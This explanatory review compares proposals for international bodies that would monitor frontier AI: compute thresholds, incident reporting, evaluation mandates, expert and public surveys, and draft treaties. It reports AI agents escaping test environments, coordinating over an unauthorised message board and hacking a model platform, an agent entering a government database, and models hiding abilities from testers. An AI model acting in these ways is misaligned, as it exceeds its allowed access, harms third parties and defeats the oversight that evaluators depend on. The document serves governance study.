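# International bodies for monitoring advanced AI: who takes part, what is reported and who evaluates

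## What a monitoring body would do and the choices in its design

An international monitoring body for advanced AI would gather information from many countries about the most capable AI systems, check some of it, and pass it on to governments. Nobody has yet created one with the power to inspect. Since 2023, researchers, diplomats and AI companies have proposed versions ranging from a committee of scientists who read published papers to an agency that could block the release of a model. People who want an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may have quite different bodies in mind.

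"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models learn from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, observed that a frontier model can be outdated and widely available a year later, and that there is no agreed measure for deciding which models count as frontier. They put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Such costs help explain why a few companies, most of them American, dominate the field. China comes next, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts its best models about seven months behind those of the United States.

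Rule-makers often count the computation used in training, known as compute, for lack of a better measure. A compute threshold is an amount above which some duty applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Suppose a company must report any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and it runs 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), with each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company must report the run. If it had stopped after 20 days, it would have used about 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would not have had to report.

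A threshold of this kind becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the FLOP count, but better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed, so equally capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. The same problem affects treaties that would use a FLOP threshold as a ceiling on training. Finke notes that even a ceiling below current practice would slow progress without stopping it, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

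### Why national oversight may not be enough

A government can regulate developers in its own country but still be harmed by what happens elsewhere. Ho and colleagues' main argument for international action is that people use AI products across borders and that the effects of misuse and accidents cross borders too. In July 2026 a group of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australian law could not have governed how an American company tested its agents. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of that autumn's UN meetings by the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New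 York University, describes both incidents.

Rivalry weakens oversight in the countries that host the developers. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), lawmakers in the United States and China appear to be backing away from ambitious rules because each government fears falling behind the other. If each could check that the other was taking the same precautions, caution would put it at less of a disadvantage. This is an argument for verification in particular, because a forum for discussion would not let the governments check each other's precautions.

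Most other states have no frontier developers to regulate and lack the means to test the AI models they import. Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told the UN that not all countries were likely to have sufficiently robust testing within five years. A shared body could do this testing for them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that cooperation, and so a monitoring body, may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around its models. But Finke measures that lead in months, and the strategy would leave every other country dependent on whatever American companies and agencies chose to disclose.

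### Four functions

Proposals often run together four jobs that need different staff, different powers and different degrees of consent:

- **Scientific assessment** means that experts weigh published evidence and tell governments what it supports.
- **Monitoring** means that a body collects information about particular models, companies or data centres as events unfold.
- **Verification** means checking that what a state or company has declared is true and that it is keeping its commitments.
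- **Enforcement** means imposing a consequence on whoever breaks the rules.

If a developer declares that it trained no model above the agreed limit this year, a monitoring body files the declaration and compares it with last year's. A verification body checks the declaration by requesting chip records or sending inspectors. Enforcement begins only if the declaration proves false, and someone else may be responsible for it. Judging whether the limit was set at the right level is a matter for scientific assessment.

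Nuclear governance already divides the work in this way. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the commitments and the IAEA independently checks compliance. The main threat to a state that fails to comply is action by the UN Security Council. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore need a treaty to set commitments and some power willing to act on the agency's findings.

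The difference between the functions was already blurred when the idea reached the UN. On 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity (Guterres 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). He named three bodies as models: the IAEA, which inspects; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards and audits how states apply them; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses science. The new entity would help countries share the benefits of AI, reduce its risks and administer agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". Guterres acknowledged that powerful models were already available to the public, that AI tools could move around the world with very little trace, and that private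 companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

Guterres then convened a group of experts, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, but no agency. The group found that nobody had yet made the case for reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It also named developments that might justify an agency, including the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, and warned that a response that waits for the threat to appear may come too late. The episode in which agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's platform is fairly direct evidence on whether that condition is met, but one contained episode does not settle the question.

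### Who takes part

Participants can be observers, advisers or voting members. Observers attend meetings and receive the papers. Advisers comment on drafts but do not decide the final text. Voting members help decide rules, budgets and findings. States, companies and scientists need not all have the same role.

Even observer status would give many states a larger role than they have now. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that, of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, seven countries were party to all and 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. A body with few members can act faster, but it has a weak claim to set rules for non-members.

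Scientists usually serve as advisers, and it matters who chooses them. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to the expert panel behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Those representatives gave only technical feedback, and the panel endorses no particular policy. By contrast, the 39 members of the UN advisory body served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. A government pays attention to its own nominee, who may share its caution. Independent members can be blunter, but governments may not feel bound to listen to them.

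The role of companies is hard to settle because they hold most of the information and are also the ones being monitored. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council in September 2026 but had no vote. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a small body to review how AI laboratories control their own decisions. Its five seats would go to AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and a sector that uses AI, with none reserved for a developer.

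### What must be reported

A reporting duty sets out who reports what to whom, what triggers the report and how quickly it is due. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks national rules down in a similar way, separately recording the party that must act, the authority that receives the result, the timing and whether the wording is "must", "should" or "may".

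A hypothetical rule shows why each part matters. The developer of any model above the compute threshold would have to tell its national AI security institute (a government body that tests frontier models) within 72 hours of discovering that the model has gained access to a computer outside its test environment. If developers had to report only proven damage, near misses would go unrecorded. Without the deadline, a report might arrive after other developers had made the same mistake. If the institute did not have to pass the report on, other countries would learn of the incident only when it decided to tell them.

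Existing proposals differ most over which incidents should be reported. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted states to voluntarily share significant incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their own agencies. That is a high bar, and the scheme sets no deadline. Apollo Research proposed a UN AI Observatory that would track harms, incidents and near misses. This lower bar would bring in far more reports, many of them trivial, but would be more likely to expose a pattern early. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the UN's scientific panel has pointed out that any one country or organisation will miss some patterns because it sees too few of the incidents.

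Those who report incidents must first agree on what an incident is. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked at the same meeting for systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

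### Who evaluates, and with what authority

Apollo Research defines an evaluation as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". To measure a capability, a tester might give a model the same flawed program 100 times and count how often it finds and exploits the flaw. The tester could measure a propensity by giving the model an ordinary office task on the same machine and counting how often it exploits the flaw unasked. Propensities can matter more than capabilities and are harder to measure. Neither count proves a model safe, and Hausenloy and Dennis stress that testers can miss abilities that emerge only after release.

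The weakest evaluation mandate lets a body review what developers report about their own tests. *Who Can Say No?* proposes an even lighter role, in which reviewers with no access to the model would read a company's answers about who holds control and judge whether they are sound. Their only power would be to reveal that a company had gone ahead without an answer.

A monitoring body could also test models by invitation, as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) judges that the institute has published more about its results than any other voluntary scheme. The weakness of this approach is that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access before release, so a refusal can go unnoticed. A duty to publish refusals would impose little burden and would not require the power to compel access.

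If a stronger mandate compels access to models, the law has to specify how deep that access goes, because testers who can examine a model's internal workings learn more than those who can only put questions to it. Even then, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, mandatory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient if a model can hide abilities from its testers.

In the most powerful design, the body decides whether a model may be released. It then needs a standard for what counts as safe enough, and it shares the blame if a model it approved does harm. A body that only reports its findings leaves governments to set that standard and take the blame.

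### How to judge a design

Five criteria recur in the literature, under various names.

A monitoring body is effective if it detects serious problems and changes how people respond to them. Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology doubt that an AI monitoring body would do this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects their objections, chiefly that software spreads and changes in ways that nuclear material does not.

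Legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to the rules helped make them, but involving them takes time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that standard-setters involve many parties, resist capture by industry and keep up with the technology, and acknowledges that these aims can conflict. Finke reports that the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a project could start and finish between the meetings of a body that met once a year.

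Confidentiality covers trade secrets, security weaknesses and military uses. In principle, a verifier could confirm that a company obeyed a rule without learning anything else. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such privacy-preserving methods do not yet meet the standard a treaty would need. For now, stronger checks require giving someone access to more confidential information.

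Political acceptability is whether the states that matter would join and stay. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification, even while assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they fear it less, sovereignty matters even more. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A serious enough incident could change such positions, but the designers of an institution cannot count on that.

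### From 2023 to December 2026

Guterres convened the advisory body in October 2023, three months after the Security Council's first debate. In September 2024 it published its final report, and all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to closer cooperation on AI. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. By September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up, and the heads of several rival companies backed the idea. That month leaders of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN members to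 explore a new institution. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. On 25 November a UN committee passed a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*). The text would confirm that the UN has a part in convening states on civilian uses of AI, a far smaller step than creating an inspectorate. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office, so the next Secretary-General will have to deal with the question.

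## Comparative studies and expert surveys of institutional models

Scholars compare designs for international AI monitoring bodies because they can't yet compare results. Most consider the tasks such a body would perform and look at organisations that do similar work in other fields. This method can expose a flaw in a design, such as relying on inspectors whom no state has a reason to admit, but it can't show how likely the design is to succeed. A few researchers have instead surveyed experts or the public. The answers are fair evidence of which bodies people would accept but much weaker evidence of which would work, since no respondent has seen one in operation.

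### Four models from 2023

Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven that included four staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, began by listing eight functions an international body might perform: support safety research, build scientific consensus, develop frontier AI, give countries access to it, set standards, help states apply them, monitor compliance, and control inputs such as chips. They then judged which functions would serve each of four aims: spreading benefits, harmonising regulation, making development safe, and managing rivalry between states. They judged that monitoring clearly helps only with managing rivalry, and "maybe" with making development safe. Governments that already want to regulate may need only common standards and some help applying them.

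The group sorted the eight functions into four model institutions, only one of which would check on anybody.

A **Commission on Frontier AI** would assess the evidence on risks and opportunities, as the IPCC does for climate change. Governments would be its members and, if it copied the IPCC, would nominate its experts. Ho and colleagues wanted broad geographic representation in the deciding bodies and a majority of scientists in the working groups. They noted that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. They also thought politics could distort the findings, because AI has no established discipline like climate science to limit the influence of governments' preferences. They concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build a consensus, and that a smaller,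 less formal panel might keep up better with developments in AI.

An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would do the monitoring. It would also set standards, help states apply them and possibly check compliance. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could instead examine each country's laws and enforcement, as ICAO does, and as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for rules against money laundering. Or it could send inspectors into large data centres. States would be less likely to agree to more intrusive checks. If a small club of like-minded states founded the organisation, it might struggle to enlist others later. It would also have to keep its standards current and, with billions of people using AI every day, decide which systems to exempt.

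A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would buy or build advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly. It would be a partnership of governments and companies, similar to Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries. States could gain access to its technology by accepting oversight. But many countries lack the skills and infrastructure to use such technology, and distributing powerful general-purpose models could also spread their risks. The Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

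An **AI Safety Project** would bring leading researchers together in one well-equipped institution, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, with wider membership later. The project would need access to the companies' models, which the companies might refuse because a visiting researcher could copy one. It could also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they may do more good.

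Ho and colleagues showed that a single "AI agency" would combine jobs that involve different members and can fail in different ways. They did not argue that their grouping was the best one.

### An observatory

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, proposed something between a scientific commission and a monitoring body. The observatory would have six activities:

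- keep a global database of incidents in a standard format, recording each system's purpose, use, training and evaluation
- register the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, and ideally set rules for outside access to models
- pool basic data on spending, locations and uses
- run working groups on the effects of AI on jobs, education, media and health care
- offer governments policy options and model laws
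- publish an annual report with forecasts for the next two or three years.

Governments, scientific bodies and universities would be among the members, and they would nominate the contributors. Governments would keep all decisions about regulation.

The incident database and the register are forms of monitoring, and the rest is assessment and advice. The register would select systems by how many people they affect, for how many hours and with what stakes, so it would include a popular chatbot but miss a more capable model still inside a laboratory. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 would probably not have been on the register. The database could have recorded the episode, but only after somebody disclosed it. Mulgan and colleagues complained that developers deliberately keep much of the most important work secret. Their main answer was to reward whistleblowers, and they described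 no power to demand information.

### Certifying states rather than companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. The organisation would set standards and judge whether each state had written them into national law and was enforcing them on its own developers. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and a state would have to enforce restrictions on that trade to be certified.

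Since the organisation would examine laws and regulators, its staff would not need to enter a laboratory or handle a model. That protects trade secrets and leaves domestic regulation to governments. However, the organisation would see only as much as the national regulator sees. A country with good laws could keep its certificate while a company hid a dangerous training run from the regulator. The scheme also covers only civilian AI.

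The import ban has some support from other fields. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten think the ban would be a powerful incentive if the United States and China both adopted it. If either stayed out, the certified states would have to shut out products containing that country's AI, and few could afford to.

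### Four institutions that support one another

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024; online July 2025) treats four institutions as parts of one system. Domestic law would require developers to give notice of large training runs, protect their models from theft, open data centres to audit and eventually seek approval before release. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and check that they were working. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar members from selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with companies, at a few heavily secured sites.

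Belfield's agency would look at companies and data centres where the Trager organisation would look at states, although Belfield regards the difference as one of degree. The agency would grow in five phases:

1. National AI security institutes test the next generation of frontier models, which produces evidence about how dangerous the models are.
2. The institutes share data and methods through their international network. A test that several of them adopt becomes a standard in practice.
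3. Governments turn the common practice into agreed safeguards at the AI summits, perhaps with a permanent secretariat.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by checking that companies have published what they promised and comparing it with auditors' findings. Remote checks on computing follow.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres on a trial basis, for instance to see whether anyone has tampered with randomly chosen chips.

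The first steps are realistic. By the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Scholefield and colleagues report. Each early phase would also be useful even if the next one never came. The hard step is from voluntary cooperation to outside checks, and Belfield relies on the threat of losing chip supplies to get states to accept them. The paper estimates that the relevant chips are about one in 400,000 of all chips made, and that reports from six companies could start a register of them. But the threat works on importers and gives Washington no reason to accept inspection of American companies.

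Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general antagonism, China's objections to existing export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency could harmonise rules among allies, but it could not reassure the United States about China, and Ho and colleagues thought monitoring was most useful for addressing rivalry between states. Export controls have not removed that rivalry either, since Finke finds that the American lead is small.

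The paper answers three common objections to an "IAEA for AI". The first is that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that a finished model may be, but that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which outsiders can detect. The second is that the IAEA has failed, to which Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful. The third is that states do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons. Belfield sees considerable agreement that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expects testing to settle more of the question. This reply is the least convincing, because governments can agree that a technology is dangerous and still not want an agency. The White House still opposed global governance after two more years of testing.

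Belfield openly states that the whole scheme assumes frontier training will keep needing so much computing power that only five to ten companies can afford it. Better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the case for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the proposals of Ho, Belfield and Scholefield all depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. This is a fair criticism of Belfield's later phases, but it does not apply to a scientific commission or an incident database, which need no such mechanisms.

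### Where the proposals agree

Scholefield and colleagues review proposals published since 2023 for international agreements. They recommend a treaty of their own, under which national institutes could have dangerous development paused.

Most of the reviewed proposals would regulate models above a compute threshold and revise the threshold as algorithms improve. The threshold would serve as a first filter, followed by closer examination to decide whether a model is dangerous. Many proposals also call for examining a developer's security, and sometimes its management, as regulators do in other high-risk industries.

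The proposals agree on setting a threshold for training compute, but their figures range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. By Belfield's estimates, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. The lowest threshold would cover a model weaker than almost anything now in use, and the body would have to monitor a very large number of developers. The highest would have let it concentrate on a few companies when GPT-4 appeared. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a single international laboratory could train models, and some a third, above which nobody could.

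The authors also disagree about legal form. Most of those who want thresholds would put them in a treaty. Others think a treaty can't be achieved for now, because states are competing and ratification is slow. They would use voluntary commitments to strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and institutes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes such a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions as a possible alternative to one agency. A regime complex would be easier to build, but a developer's home state could stay out of any part it found inconvenient.

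Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers in the review, assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone stops it. He wants tests that would convince them, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe, but concede that nobody can yet fully do so. If a monitoring body had only weak evidence, development would continue under Righetti's assumption but stop under Miotti and Wasil's proposal.

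The review is good evidence of what advocates of an agreement want, but not of what experts in general think. Miotti co-wrote three of the eleven proposals it lists at the outset, so some of the agreement among them reflects one author's views. People who would rather not have an international body seldom draft proposals for one, so a review of proposals tends to miss their views. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents some of those views. It argues that the United States should focus on domestic arrangements and that private governance bodies can work across borders more easily than governments can. It does not oppose diplomacy, but it expects only narrow opportunities for cooperation and argues that a country with working domestic rules would be best placed to use them.

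### What experts expect

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to map experts' disagreements. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, of whom 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both. Most participants came from universities, think tanks and EU institutions, and only three worked in industry.

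One first-round statement was that by the end of the decade "robust instruments of global AI governance" would exist, through treaties or bodies such as the UN. Respondents rated its probability and desirability from 1 to 5. Of the 21 who rated desirability, 18 called it desirable or very desirable. The average rating was 4.38 for desirability and 2.91 for probability. The researchers report a weak consensus of "neutral to unlikely" on probability, but the answers were more evenly divided than that suggests. Eight people thought it unlikely or very unlikely, eight were neutral and six thought it likely or very likely. Respondents were asked about probability, not feasibility, so a low score could mean that governments can't create such instruments or merely that they won't.

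In the second round the panel rated how important five forums could be for global cooperation on AI:

| Forum | Average importance (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Cooperation on technical standards | 3.63 |
| International agreements and treaties | 3.58 |
| A new scientific body, such as an "IPCC for AI" or a "CERN for AI" | 3.42 |
| A network of AI safety institutes for monitoring and evaluation | 3.37 |
| Wide cooperation through the UN system | 2.79 |

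The order of the top four means little because there were only 19 respondents and their answers differed widely. The UN's lower score stands out more, and the study links it to doubts about the UN's effectiveness and speed. The panel also leaned slightly against making the safety of frontier systems the main focus of international cooperation (average agreement 2.68). Several members were more concerned about the concentration of power in a few companies, which a body that monitored only dangerous capabilities would not address.

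Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that their panel was European and included few people from industry, which may have tilted the results toward formal regulation. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and people who want AI governance may have been more likely to respond. Participants did not see the full first-round results during the second round, so the survey could not test whether argument would have changed their minds. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026.

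The Millennium Project, a foresight network, ran a larger and looser survey in the last six weeks of 2023. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can tackle new problems about as well as people or better. Participants could read one another's comments and revise their answers until the deadline. According to The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. They rated five global models, and these shares thought each would be highly or very highly effective:

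- a body of governments, companies and others, working with narrow AI systems that carry out its functions: 51%
- a UN agency for AGI that leaves some tasks to other international organisations: 47%
- a decentralised AGI that nobody owns: 45%
- the most powerful chips in a limited number of internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members: 42%
- a UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and for narrower AI, including frontier models: 41%.

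The most and least popular options were ten percentage points apart, and a UN agency scored barely higher than having no owner at all. The network recruited participants through its own branches and contacts, so the percentages do not represent any wider profession. Still, even people interested enough to join such an exercise had no clear favourite. Their preferences about features were clearer. Seventy per cent gave one of the top two scores to an ability to switch off a system that breaks the rules, but only 29% did so for continuous auditing through software embedded in every system, the most intrusive form of monitoring.

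Finke proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they believe in and which remedies they favour. He expects their answers to conflict, with no clear majority at present. Such a survey would still be more useful to the designers of a monitoring body than another European panel, because an agreement is most likely to fail between those two countries.

### What the American public says

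For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a national panel run by the research organisation RAND. They asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 48% answered 10 and 78% answered 6 or more. The question gave the US government and a non-profit as examples of such an entity, so the result shows support for oversight in general.

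They then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose one of the options, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership, ahead of the US government and private firms, even though 72% had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

Each extra point respondents gave to the importance of monitoring raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, compared with 12% for the US government. Worry about Chinese leadership made respondents more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but had no clear effect on support for a multinational partnership. An international body may therefore lose public support when rivalry with China dominates the debate, even if people want monitoring as much as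 before.

The wording limits what the poll can show about monitoring. Running an AI system differs from inspecting someone else's, so the answers are more relevant to a Frontier AI Collaborative or an allied project than to an inspectorate. Respondents could also have taken "multinational partnership" to mean anything from a UN agency to a group of companies.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled American adults on who should determine its development. The top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and the companies developing AI came fourth. The result is consistent with RAND's, but a campaign group chose the questions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards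 to every alternative they were offered, which is evidence of demand for binding rules regardless of who checks compliance.

### The models against the criteria

The table compares the main models on the five criteria. Entries marked "Data" come from the surveys, and the rest are based on the proposers' own arguments or inferred from their designs. The survey questions do not match the models exactly, so each figure is for the nearest equivalent in the surveys.

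| Model | Effectiveness | Legitimacy | Speed | Confidentiality | Political acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Informs governments but checks nobody | Broad membership, but open to political pressure | Slow if governments must approve the text | Little risk, since it reads published work | Data: experts rate a new scientific body 3.42 out of 5 for importance |
| Global AI Observatory | Finds patterns, but only in what others disclose | Governments and scientists both belong | Faster than the IPCC by design | Some risk from the register and model access | Must win over the main powers and companies |
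| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Depends on how far it may inspect. Data: 47% expect a UN-led agency to be highly effective | Strong only with broad membership | Standards may lag behind the technology | Risk grows with inspection | Data: 18 of 21 experts want global instruments by 2030, and 6 of 22 expect them |
| Certification of states | As good as the national regulators | The same test for every state | New laws must come first | Good, since it examines states | Import bans are costly if a major power stays out |
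| International AI Agency with a chip agreement | Strong while training needs scarce chips | Divides states into those with chips and those without | Years or decades | Inspections could expose secrets | Probably excludes China |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Indirect, by rewarding compliance | Data: partnerships lead among Americans who chose an operator | Must first build skills and infrastructure | Could spread dangerous models | Attractive to states without developers |
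| AI Safety Project | Improves tests but oversees nobody | Narrow at first | Depends on deals with companies | Companies may fear copying | Data: shares the Commission's 3.42, as one question covered both |
| US-led allied partnership | Leaves fewer sites to watch | Broader than one company or state, but excludes rivals | A pilot project comes first | Strong security at shared sites | Rivals may see a threat |

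All the data are opinions, and none concern speed or confidentiality. Researchers could measure both without waiting for a treaty. Belfield recommends pilot projects to work out how inspectors can do their job without giving away secrets. A trial at one willing company's data centre would show how long an inspection takes and what inspectors learn beyond what they need to know.

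## Draft treaties that spell out the duties

Anyone drafting a treaty has to settle details that a study comparing institutional models can leave open, such as whether a developer must hand over its training data before a run starts or only if something goes wrong, and whether a rival government may see the model. Two proposals from 2025 give very different answers. One would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, while the other would let it continue as long as public testers were satisfied that the risk was acceptable.

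### The November 2025 draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could wipe out humanity. Their agreement would stop large training runs, possibly for decades, while leaving existing models in use. Readers who think the danger is much lower will find many of its powers disproportionate. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which the drafters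 add that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, to which they could admit other states. The council would set policy, pay the budget and act only by consensus. Other member states could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. Companies and scientists would have no seat. The text mentions scientists mainly as people to monitor, since officials could interview those who had worked on restricted research, and as possible whistleblowers, whom the agreement would protect.

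The monitoring body, the Coalition Technical Body, would receive declarations, coordinate chip tracking, monitor training runs and test models. The council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a compute threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either council member could also veto the body's decisions, so the Director-General would have little independence.

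Article IV sorts training runs by the computation they use:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. Many strong models are already public, and nobody can stop people from using them, but a government can stop large upgrades. The ban on new training would begin at a level that existing models have already passed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same figures. The Technical Body could make exceptions even above the ban threshold, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars.

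Under Article XIII, the Technical Body's own officials would test models, at its facilities or in monitored data centres, with methods of its choosing. The mandate covers only models that come from declared training within the limits, so the strongest models that existed when the agreement took effect would not be tested unless someone trained them further. This gap is odd, because the commentary itself warns that new ways of prompting an old model could make it much more capable. The stated purpose of the tests is to show whether the thresholds need revising, and the article gives the body no power to withdraw a finished model that does badly. During training, however, the body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

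No government would gain access to a model trained elsewhere unless the owner agreed. Governments might learn which tests the body had run and receive a summary of the results. Article X may conflict with this, because it requires the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering. It is unclear whether that includes full test results or a company's training code, and other countries would want to know before they joined.

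The public would learn the least. The Director-General could release detailed findings if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but the draft sets no lower threshold for other serious findings and requires no regular public report. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA publishes detailed reports despite its confidentiality rules, so they could have asked for the same here.

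### The conditional treaty of March 2025

Scholefield and colleagues list provisions instead of drafting articles, and they leave more for others to decide. Their treaty names no FLOP figure. National AI security institutes would set the threshold, choose how to calculate it and revise it over time, perhaps adding other measures. Ideally it would cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China as members. Developers of models above the threshold would face three kinds of audit:

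- **Models:** The institutes or other public bodies would test for dangerous abilities during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. They would have "grey-box" or "white-box" access, meaning a partial or full view of the model's internal workings. At its fullest, this includes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and permission to retrain the model.
- **Information security:** Auditors, who could come from accredited private firms, would check how well the developer protects its models from theft.
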